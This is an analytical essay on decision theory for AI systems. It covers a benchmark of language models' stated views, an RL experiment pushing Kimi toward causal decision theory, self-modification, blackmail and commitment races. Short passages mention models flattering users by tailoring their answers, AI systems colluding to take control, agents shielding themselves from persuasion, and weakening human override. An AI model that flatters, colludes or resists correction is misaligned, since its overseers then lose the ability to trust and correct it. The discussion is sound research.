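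The trend doesn't show which rival theory the models prefer, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions. The commentary suggests that the Claude models are really moving towards something like FDT, which a benchmark built around EDT and CDT can't quite measure. A member of the DTBench team checked this against Opus 4.7's answers. Excluding questions that also test other things, the model departed at least partly from the EDT answer on 17 questions. FDT agrees with EDT on 13 of those, so a preference for FDT can't explain most of the departures.

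Questions that test other things besides decision theory can distort a score. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will produce an agent that behaves more like a causal agent than an evidential one, and the model must say whether the assistant has to warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. The benchmark counts this as the CDT answer, but someone could also give it because they thought the matter too minor to mention.

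### What the models answer

In early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* put Newcomb's problem to four American models (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three Chinese ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-Max). All seven took one box. The author then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could hold only $1,001 instead of $1,000,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, the average payoffs are:

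- One box: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Even an evidential agent should now take both boxes, unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95% of the time. DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. Grok calculated roughly the same two figures but stayed with one box, which the author considers more principled. However, FDT also recommends taking both at 99% accuracy, so Grok seems to have repeated a familiar answer instead of applying a theory. Claude also stayed with one box, but it compared $1,001 with $1,000, which is the right comparison only if the predictor never errs.

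Qwen declined to give a personal answer to the follow-up questions. The other six models all said they would smoke in the lesion case, though Kimi gave its answer with little confidence. FDT recommends both one-boxing and smoking. But a model may recognise a famous problem and know the usual answer. On a DTBench problem with the same structure as a version of the lesion case, Opus 4.7 chose the equivalent of not smoking, although FDT and refined versions of EDT both recommend the opposite.

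The author calls the survey an exploration and would have liked to run each question thousands of times. The models' confidence varied with the wording. The author was logged in to a personal account when questioning two of the models, though anonymous runs gave about the same results.

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that two more recent models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT as the correct decision theory 100 times out of 100. One commenter points out that people who bring up FDT are usually fans of it, so the models may be tailoring their answers to what such users probably want to hear.

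### Training Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas

The same work reports an experiment on Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a one-off prisoner's dilemma against another instance of the model with the same weights and prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to keep the standard price or cut it. Others hide the game in a trivial task, such as writing a haiku, where mentioning a river counts as cooperating. In half the prompts, cooperating meant giving up 1 point so the other instance gained 2. In the other half, defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points instead of 2. The prompts avoided words like "twin" and "defect", but Kimi reliably recognised the game anyway.

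At each training step, Kimi answered each prompt 16 times. The researchers gave every answer the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then made answers that scored above the group's average more likely, and those below it less likely. In the prompts where defecting against a cooperator earned 2 points, the scores are:

| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's score | Defector's score | Group average |
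|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 1.60 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.60 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every mixed group, defectors score above the average and cooperators below it, so training makes defection more common. Kimi therefore moves down the table, even though the average score falls with each row. A group in which every answer cooperates doesn't push Kimi either way, because every score equals the average, but if even one answer defects, training reinforces it.

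The researchers published sample answers to the vendor prompt. At steps 1 and 35, Kimi recognized that slashing the price is better whatever the other vendor does, but held the price because it reasoned that its copy would make the same choice. At step 70, it still expected its copy to reason identically, but concluded that both would therefore slash the price.

After training converged, the researchers tested whether it had also changed Kimi's views. In 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Another answer, which had agreed with neither theory, now agreed only with CDT. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had agreed only with EDT switched to CDT. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the capability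 questions correctly, so the shift wasn't simply a loss of the ability to tell what the theories recommend.

Only 3 of the 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were stag hunts (games in which cooperating pays only if the other player also cooperates), and 3 were abstract. The predictor questions are closer to the training than they look, because defecting against a twin has the same structure as taking the second box in one version of Newcomb's problem. The abstract questions are better evidence that the effect spread, but the only two answers that moved towards EDT were to abstract questions.

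### Why training ignores the predictor

A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* explains the mechanism with a simple version of Newcomb's problem. Let p be the model's probability of taking one box, which the predictor knows. Let x be 1 if the model takes one box on a particular attempt, and 0 if it takes both. The reward is:

10p − x

A model certain to be a one-boxer gets 10 from the prediction, but taking one box always costs it 1. If p is 0.9, the rewards are:

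- One box: 9 − 1 = 8
- Both boxes: 9 − 0 = 9
- Average: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 8.1

All the attempts in a group come from the same model, so p is the same for each and only x varies. Two-boxing always earns 1 more than one-boxing, so training reinforces it and p falls. The average reward is 10p − p = 9p, so it drops from 8.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.9 at p = 0.1.

If the model became slightly more likely to take one box, its average reward would rise by 9 for each unit of p, a gain of 10 from the prediction minus 1 from giving up the second box. Training responds only to the loss of 1, because it compares attempts that all face the same prediction. A causal agent makes the same comparison when it treats the contents of the box as fixed.

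Subtracting the group's average mainly removes noise and doesn't cause this. The researchers explain that with raw scores, defectors would still have earned more than cooperators, and training would still have favoured defectors on average.

The result agrees with the theorem that learners which estimate the value of each action can settle only on two-boxing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* calls a policy "ratifiable" if every action it takes is the best one for an agent following that policy. Bell and colleagues show that when an agent plays a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when neither player could gain by changing its policy alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, only defection meets that condition. Their proof doesn't cover methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as Kimi's training did, but the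 calculation with 10p − x shows why those methods lead to the same result.

Such training doesn't always lead to a bad policy. In Death in Damascus, choosing between the cities at random is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one, and some learners find it. Bell and colleagues also expect most real situations to be only partly like Newcomb's problem. Their example is a self-driving car so reliably careful that other drivers learn to cut it off. If its makers test careful and aggressive driving on random days, the other drivers can't tell which kind of day it is, so the test doesn't measure the disadvantage of being known to be careful.

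One commenter on the Kimi experiment compared the falling reward to "brain damage" and said any training method that causes it is catastrophically flawed. The researchers replied that the final model would earn more than the original against the same opponent. Against a partner that always cooperates, for example, the trained model earns at least 2 points and a cooperator earns 1. The method therefore works as the theory predicts, but this advantage is of little use to a developer whose models will mostly interact with each other.

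Other training methods could favour cooperation. Suppose defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points. If developers reward both players for their combined score, mutual cooperation earns 2 in total, a mixed pair earns 1 and mutual defection earns 0. Developers could also try many slightly different versions of a model, let each play against copies of itself, and keep the highest scorers. Several commenters expect this to favour cooperators, because a version that tends to defect would face a partner with the same tendency.

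### How far the result extends

The researchers think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games that so directly mirror a twin prisoner's dilemma. They made their experiment as simple as possible so that the effect would be easy to observe. More ordinary multi-agent training may push models towards CDT much more weakly and noisily, but there may also be far more of it. Developers might easily override the effect by training for the views they want. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

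Defecting in these games also isn't proof of causal reasoning. Two instances with the same weights can answer differently, because models choose their words partly at random. What they share is a probability of cooperating. Suppose Kimi has no idea what that probability is and considers every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should think its twin is two-thirds likely to cooperate, and if it defects, one-third. If defecting against a cooperator earns 2 points, the values according to EDT are:

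- Cooperate: 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3
- Defect: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

An evidential agent with these beliefs defects. It would cooperate if it were sure that both instances would give the same answer, but it defects if it already knows its exact probability of cooperating. So the evidence that Kimi became more causal comes mainly from its answers to other questions, not from its moves in the game.

Those answers depend on the wording, however. Before training, Kimi never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but after training it said so in 18 of 20 attempts. When the researchers instead asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training. In its reasoning after training, it seemed to persuade itself that most LessWrong users are right to consider cooperation rational.

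It is also unclear how well any model's stated views match its behaviour. If reinforcement learning pushes models towards CDT, and this affects their stated views, it is odd that more capable models favour CDT less. A commenter suggests that either the leading models aren't under much of this pressure, or their stated views don't match their behaviour. A member of the DTBench team favours the first explanation and takes the trend as evidence that companies don't yet do much of the relevant kind of training. Testing the second would require a benchmark in which the model's decisions affect its score, which the commenter hopes someone will build.

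### Would developers correct the effect?

The researchers propose a contest in which one team tries to push a model towards CDT through more realistic training, and another tries to prevent this. The defenders might teach the model to follow whatever policy it would want all its instances to follow. If defecting against a cooperator earned 2 points, the model would then always cooperate, leaving no defections to reinforce. But if the attackers raised that payoff to 4 points, the best shared policy would be to cooperate only 75% of the time, which earns 1.125 points on average, compared with 1 for always cooperating. The model would then sometimes defect, and training would reinforce those defections. The defenders might respond by giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so it wouldn't have to learn to randomise internally.

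They could also tell the model to reason causally during these games, hoping it would stop once the instruction was removed. But the instruction might lead to more defections for training to reinforce, and the habit might still spread beyond the games.

Some people wouldn't want to correct reinforcement learning's push towards CDT, because AI systems that secretly wanted to take control might find it harder to work together if they followed CDT. One commenter calls this push one of the few things about reinforcement learning that makes us safer by default. The researchers accept that CDT could hinder some takeover strategies, but they warn that CDT agents may also be more likely to fight turf wars inside a company and may miss ways of avoiding the worst outcomes.

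Commenters on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* also disagree about whether companies will deal with the problem anyway. One argues that companies have huge commercial incentives to make their systems coordinate well, at least with each other. Another replies that Son-of-CDT, the rule that a causal agent would install in its successors, would satisfy these incentives. A company has a clear reason to stop its own agents from sabotaging each other, but it earns nothing from a model that reasons well about problems such as cooperation with distant civilisations.

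The first commenter doubts that training would produce anything as specific as Son-of-CDT. In their view, if developers rewarded cooperation between copies, models would probably move towards EDT, FDT or UDT, the main theories they already know that recommend it. The Kimi experiment gives this some support, because it shows that rewarding a move in a game can change which theory a model endorses, but it tested only rewards for defection. The other side replies that a model could easily learn a simpler habit, such as asking what its developer would want or would score highly. It would then cooperate with its copies without adopting any of the three theories, and its behaviour towards an outside predictor would depend on what its developer had thought to reward.

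## Whether an agent would repair its own decision theory

A capable agent might notice that it loses money by following its decision theory, and replace the theory. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent following CDT or EDT would remove many of its own weaknesses if it could rewrite its code, but wouldn't end up with a good theory, because it would judge each replacement by the theory it already had. If they are right, developers would still have to find the right theory themselves.

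### Before and after copying

In their main example, a causal agent is going to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If their choices differ, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Events happen in this order:

1. The agent has a chance to rewrite its code.
2. Someone copies the agent.
3. The original and the copy each have a chance to rewrite their own code.
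4. They play the game.

At step 1, the copy doesn't exist yet, so a rewrite would cause both players to run the new code. Both will defect and get 1 point each if the agent keeps CDT, but they will get 2 each if it rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, so an agent following CDT would choose to replace it.

Now suppose the agent reaches step 3 without having made the change. Let q be its probability that the other player rewrites itself to cooperate, and assume that the other player otherwise defects. The agent compares:

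- Rewrite itself to cooperate: 2q
- Leave its code alone: 3q + (1 − q) = 2q + 1

The agent does better by 1 point if it leaves its code alone, whatever q is. The other player does the same calculation, so both defect and get 1 point each.

The agent wants the same thing at steps 1 and 3, but by step 3 it can no longer cause its copy to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" to cover both an agent's preferences and its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. A causal agent's target shifts over time because its choices can't affect anything that has already happened. The agent has a reason to prevent this shift at step 1, but the shift has already taken place by step 3.

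Soares and Fallenstein add that an outsider who could reprogram only one player at step 3 should make it defect, since the other player wouldn't change. The agent isn't in the outsider's position, because any reasoning that leads it to rewrite itself will lead its copy to do the same. At step 3, a causal agent in effect reasons as though it were the outsider.

### What Son-of-CDT repairs

Son-of-CDT is the decision rule that a causal agent would choose to install in itself or its successors. In the notation used earlier for CDT, an agent that installs it at time t will from then on:

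Follow the policy π with the highest Σ P_t(o | do(install π at t)) × U(o)

P_t stands for the agent's probabilities at time t. The agent imagines changing its own code at that moment and counts everything the change would cause. It keeps judging policies from that standpoint at all later times.

| Other party | Can installing the rule at t affect what it does? | What Son-of-CDT does |
|---|---|---|
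| Predictor that will read the new code | Yes | Takes one box |
| Desert driver who will read the new agent | Yes | Pays after the rescue |
| Copy made after t | Yes | Cooperates |
| Copy made before t | No | Defects |
| Predictor working from the old code | No | Takes both boxes |
| Distant agent that reasons alike | No | Gives it nothing |

The last three rows list the remaining weaknesses. Son-of-CDT also continues to pay in Retro Blackmail, where the researcher predicts the agent from its original code.

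An agent's programmers often know its original code well. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with programmers who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. Suppose they predict it from the original code, and cooperate exactly when they expect the agent to cooperate. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points, while one that defects, as Son-of-CDT does, averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

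Even the repairs in the first three rows may be less secure than they look. DiGiovanni speculates that advanced AI systems might base their commitments on both another agent's commitment and the decision theory that produced it. Such a system could treat a reformed causal agent differently from one built with the same rule, and rewriting its code wouldn't let the reformed agent change how it acquired that rule.

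### A dispute over the description

People often describe Son-of-CDT in terms of when the agent rewrites itself. If it does so at 7 a.m., the new rule counts dependence that forms after 7 and ignores dependence that formed earlier. One objection is that a causal agent should instead install a successor that counts all dependence, because that successor would do better in problems like Newcomb's.

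Suppose a predictor fills the boxes at 6 a.m. based on the agent's old code. Nothing the agent installs at 7 can change their contents, so the hybrid takes both boxes and gets $1,000 more than the other successor would. If the predictor instead reads the new code at 8, both successors take one box and get $1 million. By CDT's standards, the hybrid therefore does better in the first case and equally well in the second. The objection works only if the predictor revises its 6 a.m. prediction when it sees the successor, in which case the prediction wasn't fixed at 6.

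Son-of-CDT takes into account only what the agent's rewrite of itself can cause, and the time of a prediction matters only because it often determines whether the rewrite can affect it. If a predictor copies the agent's code before the rewrite and runs the copy afterwards, the prediction comes after the rewrite, but the rewrite still can't affect it. The same is true if a civilisation makes its decision after the rewrite but is too far away for the rewrite to influence it.

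Son-of-CDT also depends on what the agent expects to encounter. If the agent expects someone to give a large reward to agents that always pick the alphabetically first option, it may install that rule. The agent chooses a policy using the probabilities it has at time t, so it runs the usual risks of committing to a policy too early unless it also installs a way to revise its plans.

### Evidential and updateless agents

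Soares and Fallenstein write that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. Before any XOR Blackmail letter arrives, the trading system would save an average of $99.6 million by installing a rule to refuse payment. Once it has the letter, it treats refusing as evidence of a scandal, so it expects installing the same rule to lose $50 million.

Causal and evidential agents would build different successors, because a rewrite comes too late for a causal agent once it can no longer cause the result it wants, and for an evidential agent once it has learned too much. An evidential agent would install a rule that cooperates with a copy made yesterday, if it treats its own rewrite as evidence of what the copy will do. It would also agree to pay Nesov's predictor if the coin toss were tomorrow, but if it already knew that the coin had landed tails, it would install a rule that refuses.

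An evidential agent could also reject an improvement because accepting it would be evidence that the agent was damaged. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. This agent might choose the poor action because taking the best one would be evidence that cosmic rays had hit it. Similarly, an agent that was almost certain to keep its decision theory might reject a better one if the most likely explanation for switching were that something had corrupted it.

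An updateless agent never changes its standpoint, so what it learns doesn't give it a reason to change its rule. This makes it more stable than an ordinary causal or evidential agent, though Demski and his colleagues have only sketched results about when it would keep its theory. Stability also doesn't protect an updateless agent from Retro Blackmail if the agent counts only causal effects.

### Stability and correctness

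A decision theory is self-endorsing if an agent that follows it would choose to keep it. CDT often fails this test, as the copying example shows. Son-of-CDT passes, which is a problem for the view some people hold that passing is a sign that a theory is correct. An agent that follows Son-of-CDT always judges replacements from the standpoint of time t, and it already has the rule that looked best from there. So it will keep a rule that makes it pay anyone who uses its original code to blackmail it.

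A bad rule can also pass the test of self-endorsement trivially, by forbidding its own replacement. An agent that follows the rule "Choose the alphabetically first option, but never change this rule" would keep the rule however badly the agent did. Self-endorsement shows that an agent has stopped changing its theory, which is good only if the theory is good.

If CDT fails to endorse itself, that does not prove it is false, because causal theorists accept that it can be rational to make yourself act irrationally later. Whether a theory endorses itself also depends on the environment, since someone could offer a large reward to any agent that gave the theory up.

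### Are attitudes to decision theory self-correcting?

DiGiovanni cites Cooper and co-authors for the claim that AI systems' attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting. He thinks this raises the question of whether future systems' reasons to use SPIs will depend on the attitudes of earlier systems and of humans, even if nobody locks those attitudes in.

The copying argument supports the claim, since an agent that judges new theories by its old one will tend to keep some of the old one's faults. Experience may not help much either. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of a bridge may find out when it collapses, but a causal agent that takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty learns only that the predictor was accurate, which it already believed. It still thinks it would have left with nothing if it had taken only the opaque box. An evidential agent that saw the same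 empty box would think the causal agent had made an expensive mistake. The two agree on what happened, and neither has a reason to change its theory.

Attitudes towards decision theories can change, but the claim is that such changes don't reliably lead to a better theory. Causal agents abandon CDT when they foresee a use for another rule, and training on prisoner's dilemmas moved Kimi towards CDT. A commenter on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* suggests telling the trained Kimi how its training affected it, to see whether it judges that influence illegitimate and moves back. If it did, that would be some evidence that a model can correct itself, at least in its stated views.

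DiGiovanni considers these questions important but less urgent, or harder to make progress on, than other questions about SPIs, and wants to be able to hand them to future AI research assistants. If Cooper and co-authors are right, the assistants' attitudes could affect their answers, and the assistants might not notice.

### Building a causal agent anyway

Some people think that developers could safely build a causal agent and let it choose its successor. An aligned causal agent, one that shares its makers' values, would be exposed to CDT's mistakes only briefly before it installed a successor that behaves much like FDT towards everyone it meets later. CDT is also better understood than FDT, which relies on a kind of supposition that, as Soares and Fallenstein admit, nobody has fully formalised. On this view, preventing an AI takeover is far more urgent than choosing between FDT and Son-of-CDT.

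How safe this is depends partly on who has the original code. Suppose a reformed agent meets 990 perfect predictors that read its new code and offer it Newcomb's problem. It gains $999,000 from each by taking one box, or about $989 million in total. If only ten others have the old code, and each uses Retro Blackmail to extract $100 million from the agent, it loses $1 billion. The agent's makers could keep the original code secret or destroy it. But a predictor doesn't have to be perfect, so it might be able to blackmail the agent knowing only that the agent started out with CDT.

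The agent must also be able to replace its decision theory. A ban on changing its values, like the one that could rule out surrogate goals, might also apply to its decision theory and leave it following ordinary causal decision theory.

Keeping the code secret would not lead a causal agent or its successors to cooperate with distant agents. If most of the value we could influence lies in those agents' regions, the lost cooperation may matter much more than anything a blackmailer could take. A defender of CDT can reply that no choice made here changes what happens there, and that adopting a new rule doesn't change any mathematical fact about what the old one outputs. However, the same reasoning recommends defecting against an exact copy in the next room. Some defenders accept that, so this part of the dispute depends on whether CDT is right.

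The loss from ignoring ECL may also be small. If the agent's correlation with reasoners who have other values is weak, ignoring ECL even saves it from giving away resources for nothing. So the case for building a causal agent is strongest for someone who doubts ECL and can keep the original code from adversaries.

### Would intelligence bring convergence?

On a more optimistic view, all sufficiently intelligent agents will end up with nearly the same decision theory. An agent that can model its own reasoning will tend to remove habits that it can see leave it worse off. Causal and evidential agents would both install rules to cooperate with future copies, pay future rescuers and refuse future blackmailers. If two such agents first met long after rewriting themselves, they might agree on almost everything that came up.

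The two agents would still disagree about copies made before the rewrite, predictions based on old code, and distant civilisations. More intelligence wouldn't obviously remove these differences, since each agent could understand the other's theory perfectly and still prefer its own. In this respect a decision theory is more like a set of values or a prior than an ordinary factual belief that evidence can correct.

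Competition might make agents' decision theories converge even if no agent changed its mind. One commenter on the Kimi experiment imagines several models, each interacting mainly with its own copies. The models whose copies cooperate would score higher and become more common, which would favour EDT. But this process favours only behaviour that helps an agent compete. Cooperating with distant civilisations would give an agent no advantage over its competitors, so competition wouldn't spread it.

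Another possibility is to build an AI system that thinks about decision theory as a philosopher would. People usually choose between CDT and its rivals by weighing arguments and cases, and sometimes changing their minds, rather than by calculating which theory CDT would have them install. An AI system that did this well, and acted on its conclusions, might decide that it was arbitrary to ignore a prediction just because someone made it from old code. Humans would also not need to solve decision theory before such systems exist. But professional decision theorists remain divided over Newcomb's problem, so careful reasoners can apparently know the same arguments and still disagree.

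A causal agent might also try to prevent itself from being persuaded. Suppose it foresees that, if it stays open to persuasion, it will one day accept an argument for taking one box even when the prediction was based on its old code. By its current standards, it would lose $1,000 and gain nothing each time it acted on that argument, so it has a reason to install a successor that would ignore it. Developers who want a system to stay open to such arguments would have to build in that openness before the system starts judging changes to itself by CDT.

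## Which errors can be undone later

Whether an agent can put one of these mistakes right depends on four tests:

1. Can the agent detect the mistake?
2. Would it want to correct it, judging by whatever decision theory it has by then?
3. Is it still able to change its rule or its plans?
4. Have others already acted on what it did, or on what they predicted it would do?

| Error | Can it detect this? | Would it want to correct it? | Is it still able to? | Have others already acted? |
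|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to predictors | Yes | Yes, before the next prediction | Yes, if it can change its rule | Only on predictions already made |
| Missed deals | Often not | Yes, once it knows | Yes, if it survives | Yes, they went elsewhere |
| Paid ransoms | Yes | Usually, before the next threat | Yes, unless it gave up control of itself | Perhaps, if they know it paid |
| Executed threats | Yes | Not always, since refusing may have been right | It can change its policy but not undo the harm | Yes |
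| Binding commitments | Often only when they clash | Often | No | Yes, if they saw or predicted them |
| Premature updatelessness | It learns the facts but sees no mistake | No | Perhaps | Perhaps |
| Misplaced cooperation | Only by reasoning | Yes, if its reasoning changes | Yes, for what it hasn't spent or pledged | Perhaps, if they predicted it |
| Cooperation forgone | Only by reasoning | An evidential agent would, a causal one wouldn't | Yes, while it has resources left | Perhaps, if they predicted it |

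An agent that follows causal decision theory can see the money it loses to predictors, and if it can change its decision rule, it has a reason to do so before the next prediction.

Missed deals are harder to notice, because a driver who predicts that the agent won't pay and drives on leaves no trace. Developers could look for them by asking what offers a better rule would have attracted. Once the agent learns of the mistake, it can adopt a rule of paying, and later drivers who read the rule will stop. The agent can't recover this way if it needed the missed deal to survive.

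An agent that has paid a ransom can adopt a policy of refusal before the next extortionist studies it, but only if it still controls its own policy. Wei Dai points out that exploiters today can't take everything, because they need their victims alive and working and have to guard against rebellion. With more advanced technology, an extortionist could demand that the victims build an AI system aligned with the extortionist and let it take over. The victims couldn't then adopt a better policy, even if they recognized their mistake.

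If Alice presses her button, Bob can't get his $10,000 back, and he can't tell from that one loss whether refusing was a mistake. Even when refusing is a good policy, someone will occasionally carry out a threat, and dropping the policy after each loss would invite more threats.

An agent is by definition unable to undo a binding commitment. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo recalls that when he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on. A few years later, he was glad that he hadn't been able to commit himself to anything.

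An agent that becomes updateless prematurely has no motive to undo the error. It may be able to rewrite its plans, and may know that its starting beliefs were foolish, but it still judges every change by those beliefs, so someone else would have to correct it.

The two mistakes about cooperation are equally hard to detect, since distant agents never report back. But an agent that wrongly refused can start giving later with the resources it still has, while one that wrongly gave can't get anything back. If an agent spends 1% of its resources before it changes its mind, and cooperating would have raised the value of that spending by 41% (the best case in Treutlein's example), it misses about 0.4% of the value it could have produced without cooperating. The loss is much larger for a causal agent, which may never change its mind and may build successors that share its indifference to distant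 reasoners.

### Losing resources and losing the ability to revise

An agent's ability to correct its decision rule can matter more than the size of any single loss. An agent that loses half its resources in one bad deal and then corrects its rule may end up better off than one that keeps losing 1% every time it meets a predictor and can't stop.

An agent can lose the ability to correct its mistakes without noticing. It might build a successor that shares its faults, or rule out a safe Pareto improvement that it will need later. Discovering a better theory afterwards doesn't help, because the discovery no longer affects anything the agent controls. A large enough loss of resources has the same effect, because the agent has nothing left to apply a better theory to.

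### Predictions made from an earlier self

An agent may be willing and free to correct its mistake but still suffer from predictions that others made earlier. Suppose a rival gets an agent's original code and works out that the agent would accept one cent in the ultimatum game, because a cent is better than nothing. The rival then binds itself to accept no less than $9.99 of the $10. Later, the agent realises it is exploitable and adopts a rule of refusing anything below $5, but the rival is already bound.

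The new rule protects the agent from rivals who read it before making their demands. But this rival has already committed to its demand, and nothing the agent does now can change that, so the agent can only choose between a cent and nothing. If the agent designs the new rule by causal reasoning, it will add an exception that lets it accept the cent. A rival that foresees this exception can safely commit to its demand in advance.

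One objection is that the rival has no good way to decide which agents to treat like this. If it makes the same demand of every agent created after the first one that followed causal decision theory (CDT), the demand covers practically everyone, since some humans have followed CDT. If it exempts certain kinds of successor, a CDT agent has a reason to build one of those.

This objection has some force, because the rival gains only from agents that give in. If the rival gets nothing when an agent refuses, and every agent would accept an even split, demanding $9.99 earns the rival more than demanding $5 only if more than about half of the agents accept. The demand therefore fails if most reformed agents refuse it. But each causal agent expects to gain a cent by adding the exception, and if most of them add it, the demand succeeds.

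A reformed agent might also hide its history, so that others think it had a better decision theory from the start. This could fool a rival that hasn't yet obtained the original code. But an honest partner may want to see the agent's history before trusting it, so the agent could lose some deals by hiding it.

Critics have also argued that the first very powerful AI system could prevent rivals from arising. If so, predictions made by others on Earth wouldn't matter much, but the system still couldn't stop distant civilisations from predicting what systems like it would do.

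Others have the longest time to study the earliest version of an agent, which is probably also the least wise. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can retrain its own copy but can't recall the copies that others have downloaded. Anyone who made a binding decision after studying an old copy may have no reason to look at the retrained one.

### What waiting preserves

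Since some errors are permanent, an agent could put off the decisions that risk them. It would avoid binding commitments so that it could still revise its plans. It would leave people able to intervene in case it didn't want to correct itself, as with premature updatelessness. It would also postpone acausal dealings, to avoid spending resources where it would never see the results.

A simple example shows what this might be worth. Suppose an irrevocable plan has a 70% chance of gaining 30 units and a 30% chance of losing 60. The options are:

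- Commit now: 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 3
- Find out first, and commit only if the plan is good: 0.7 × 30 = 21

Waiting is better unless the agent is more than about 86% likely to lose the opportunity while it investigates.

Dai has suggested an extreme form of waiting. He thinks it could be dangerous to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything except philosophy, at least until that work recommends something else. Any decision theory we come up with may have flaws that others can exploit, so he would rather use the computation to look for those flaws than to act on the theory.

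Developers could also build a system that avoids acting on a decision theory people might reject on reflection. The system would help people work out their views before acting on them. A modest version would give early systems limited tasks. Yudkowsky has said that a causal agent might be acceptable as a first powerful system if it wasn't generally superintelligent, couldn't freely modify itself, and thought only about things fairly close to it in space, time and probability. Such a system would have less opportunity to enter a commitment race or bargain with a distant civilisation.

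However, waiting is safe only if the agent is careful about what it thinks about in the meantime. Dai is less worried that an AI system would choose CDT than that it would make subtler mistakes, such as simulating another agent for too long and losing a commitment race as a result.

### What waiting costs

While one agent waits, others may commit. In the earlier example of dividing a pie of 100, an uncommitted agent gets only 10 if the other party has committed to taking 90. The agent can still revise its plans later, but only for that smaller share.

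Delaying hurts the agent more if others foresee it. A party that commits to demanding 90 normally risks that the other side will make an incompatible commitment, leaving both with nothing. If it knows that the agent won't commit to anything this year and will accept whatever is left, it can safely demand 99, so announcing the delay in effect commits the agent to a bad deal.

To avoid this, the agent can follow a policy of graded refusal until it works out a better one. But a rival may hold out, hoping the agent will soften, and a rival that committed to its demand before learning of the policy won't respond to it. Against a fixed demand for 90 out of 100, graded refusal gets the agent about 5.6 on average, compared with 10 if it always accepted.

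Letting humans override an agent can also weaken its policy of refusing threats. Suppose Bob's AI agent never pays extortionists, but Bob can override it. Alice, who would lose $500 by carrying out her threat, can then expect to profit from demanding $1,000 if she thinks Bob is more than one-third likely to step in and pay. Bob could restore the deterrent by giving up the power to change his agent's policy during a threat, while keeping the power to change it between threats. But he then couldn't stop the agent from refusing to pay when refusal turned out to be ruinous.

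How much an agent loses by postponing acausal trade depends on what its partner can predict. A partner that can predict the agent's eventual decision can respond to it, so the agent loses little by waiting. A less capable partner might be able to predict only the agent's early behaviour, and would conclude that no trade was available. The agent would miss that deal, but as in other failed acausal trades, each side would keep what it had. An agent therefore loses much less by waiting in acausal trade than in a commitment race with a neighbour, unless the distant party makes threats.

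### Questions with no objective check

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent's judgement improves. In the example of the irrevocable plan, suppose that after long reflection the agent approves the plan 70% of the time, whether it is good or bad. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, compared with 3 for committing at once.

In 2025, DiGiovanni proposed the term "wisdom concepts" for questions where this is a serious danger. He defines them as questions where our views help determine what we mean by a catastrophic mistake, and where there is no clear objective way to verify which views are correct. Examples include which decision theory is right, what makes a starting belief reasonable, how an agent should allow for possibilities it hasn't thought of, and what it should infer from its own existence.

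DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an aligned AI system that excels at every task with objective feedback and has made civilisation secure. They consider cooperating with distant superintelligences that love creating pointy shapes. One copy is asked how likely those superintelligences are to make decisions the way it does, and after some thought it answers 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. It replies that they have worked well before, in practice and in complex simulations. But it needs a further principle to conclude that methods that worked where it could check the results will also work where it can't, and the other copy asks why it accepts that principle. Eventually they decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and idealise those views, but they don't know what "idealise" should mean.

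*Winning isn't enough* (Clifton and DiGiovanni, 2024) argues that choosing principles by whether they "win" gives very little guidance. Depending on what "winning" means, this test either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or brings in an objective that may have nothing to do with what we ultimately care about. In Newcomb's problem, for instance, a two-boxer agrees that one-boxers end up richer but denies that this is the right comparison. The paper concludes that we also need principles we accept for other reasons, such as preferring simpler hypotheses.

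If nothing outside the agent can settle these questions, its first attitudes may shape all the later ones. The first systems that people rely on will judge which arguments are good, and help design successors that judge by similar standards. DiGiovanni argues that we can't dismiss this problem by defining an aligned system as one with the attitudes we want, because we can't observe alignment in that sense. We might see that a system hasn't tried to disempower anyone and does well on tasks we can check, but we don't know whether it would also share our attitudes on matters we can't check.

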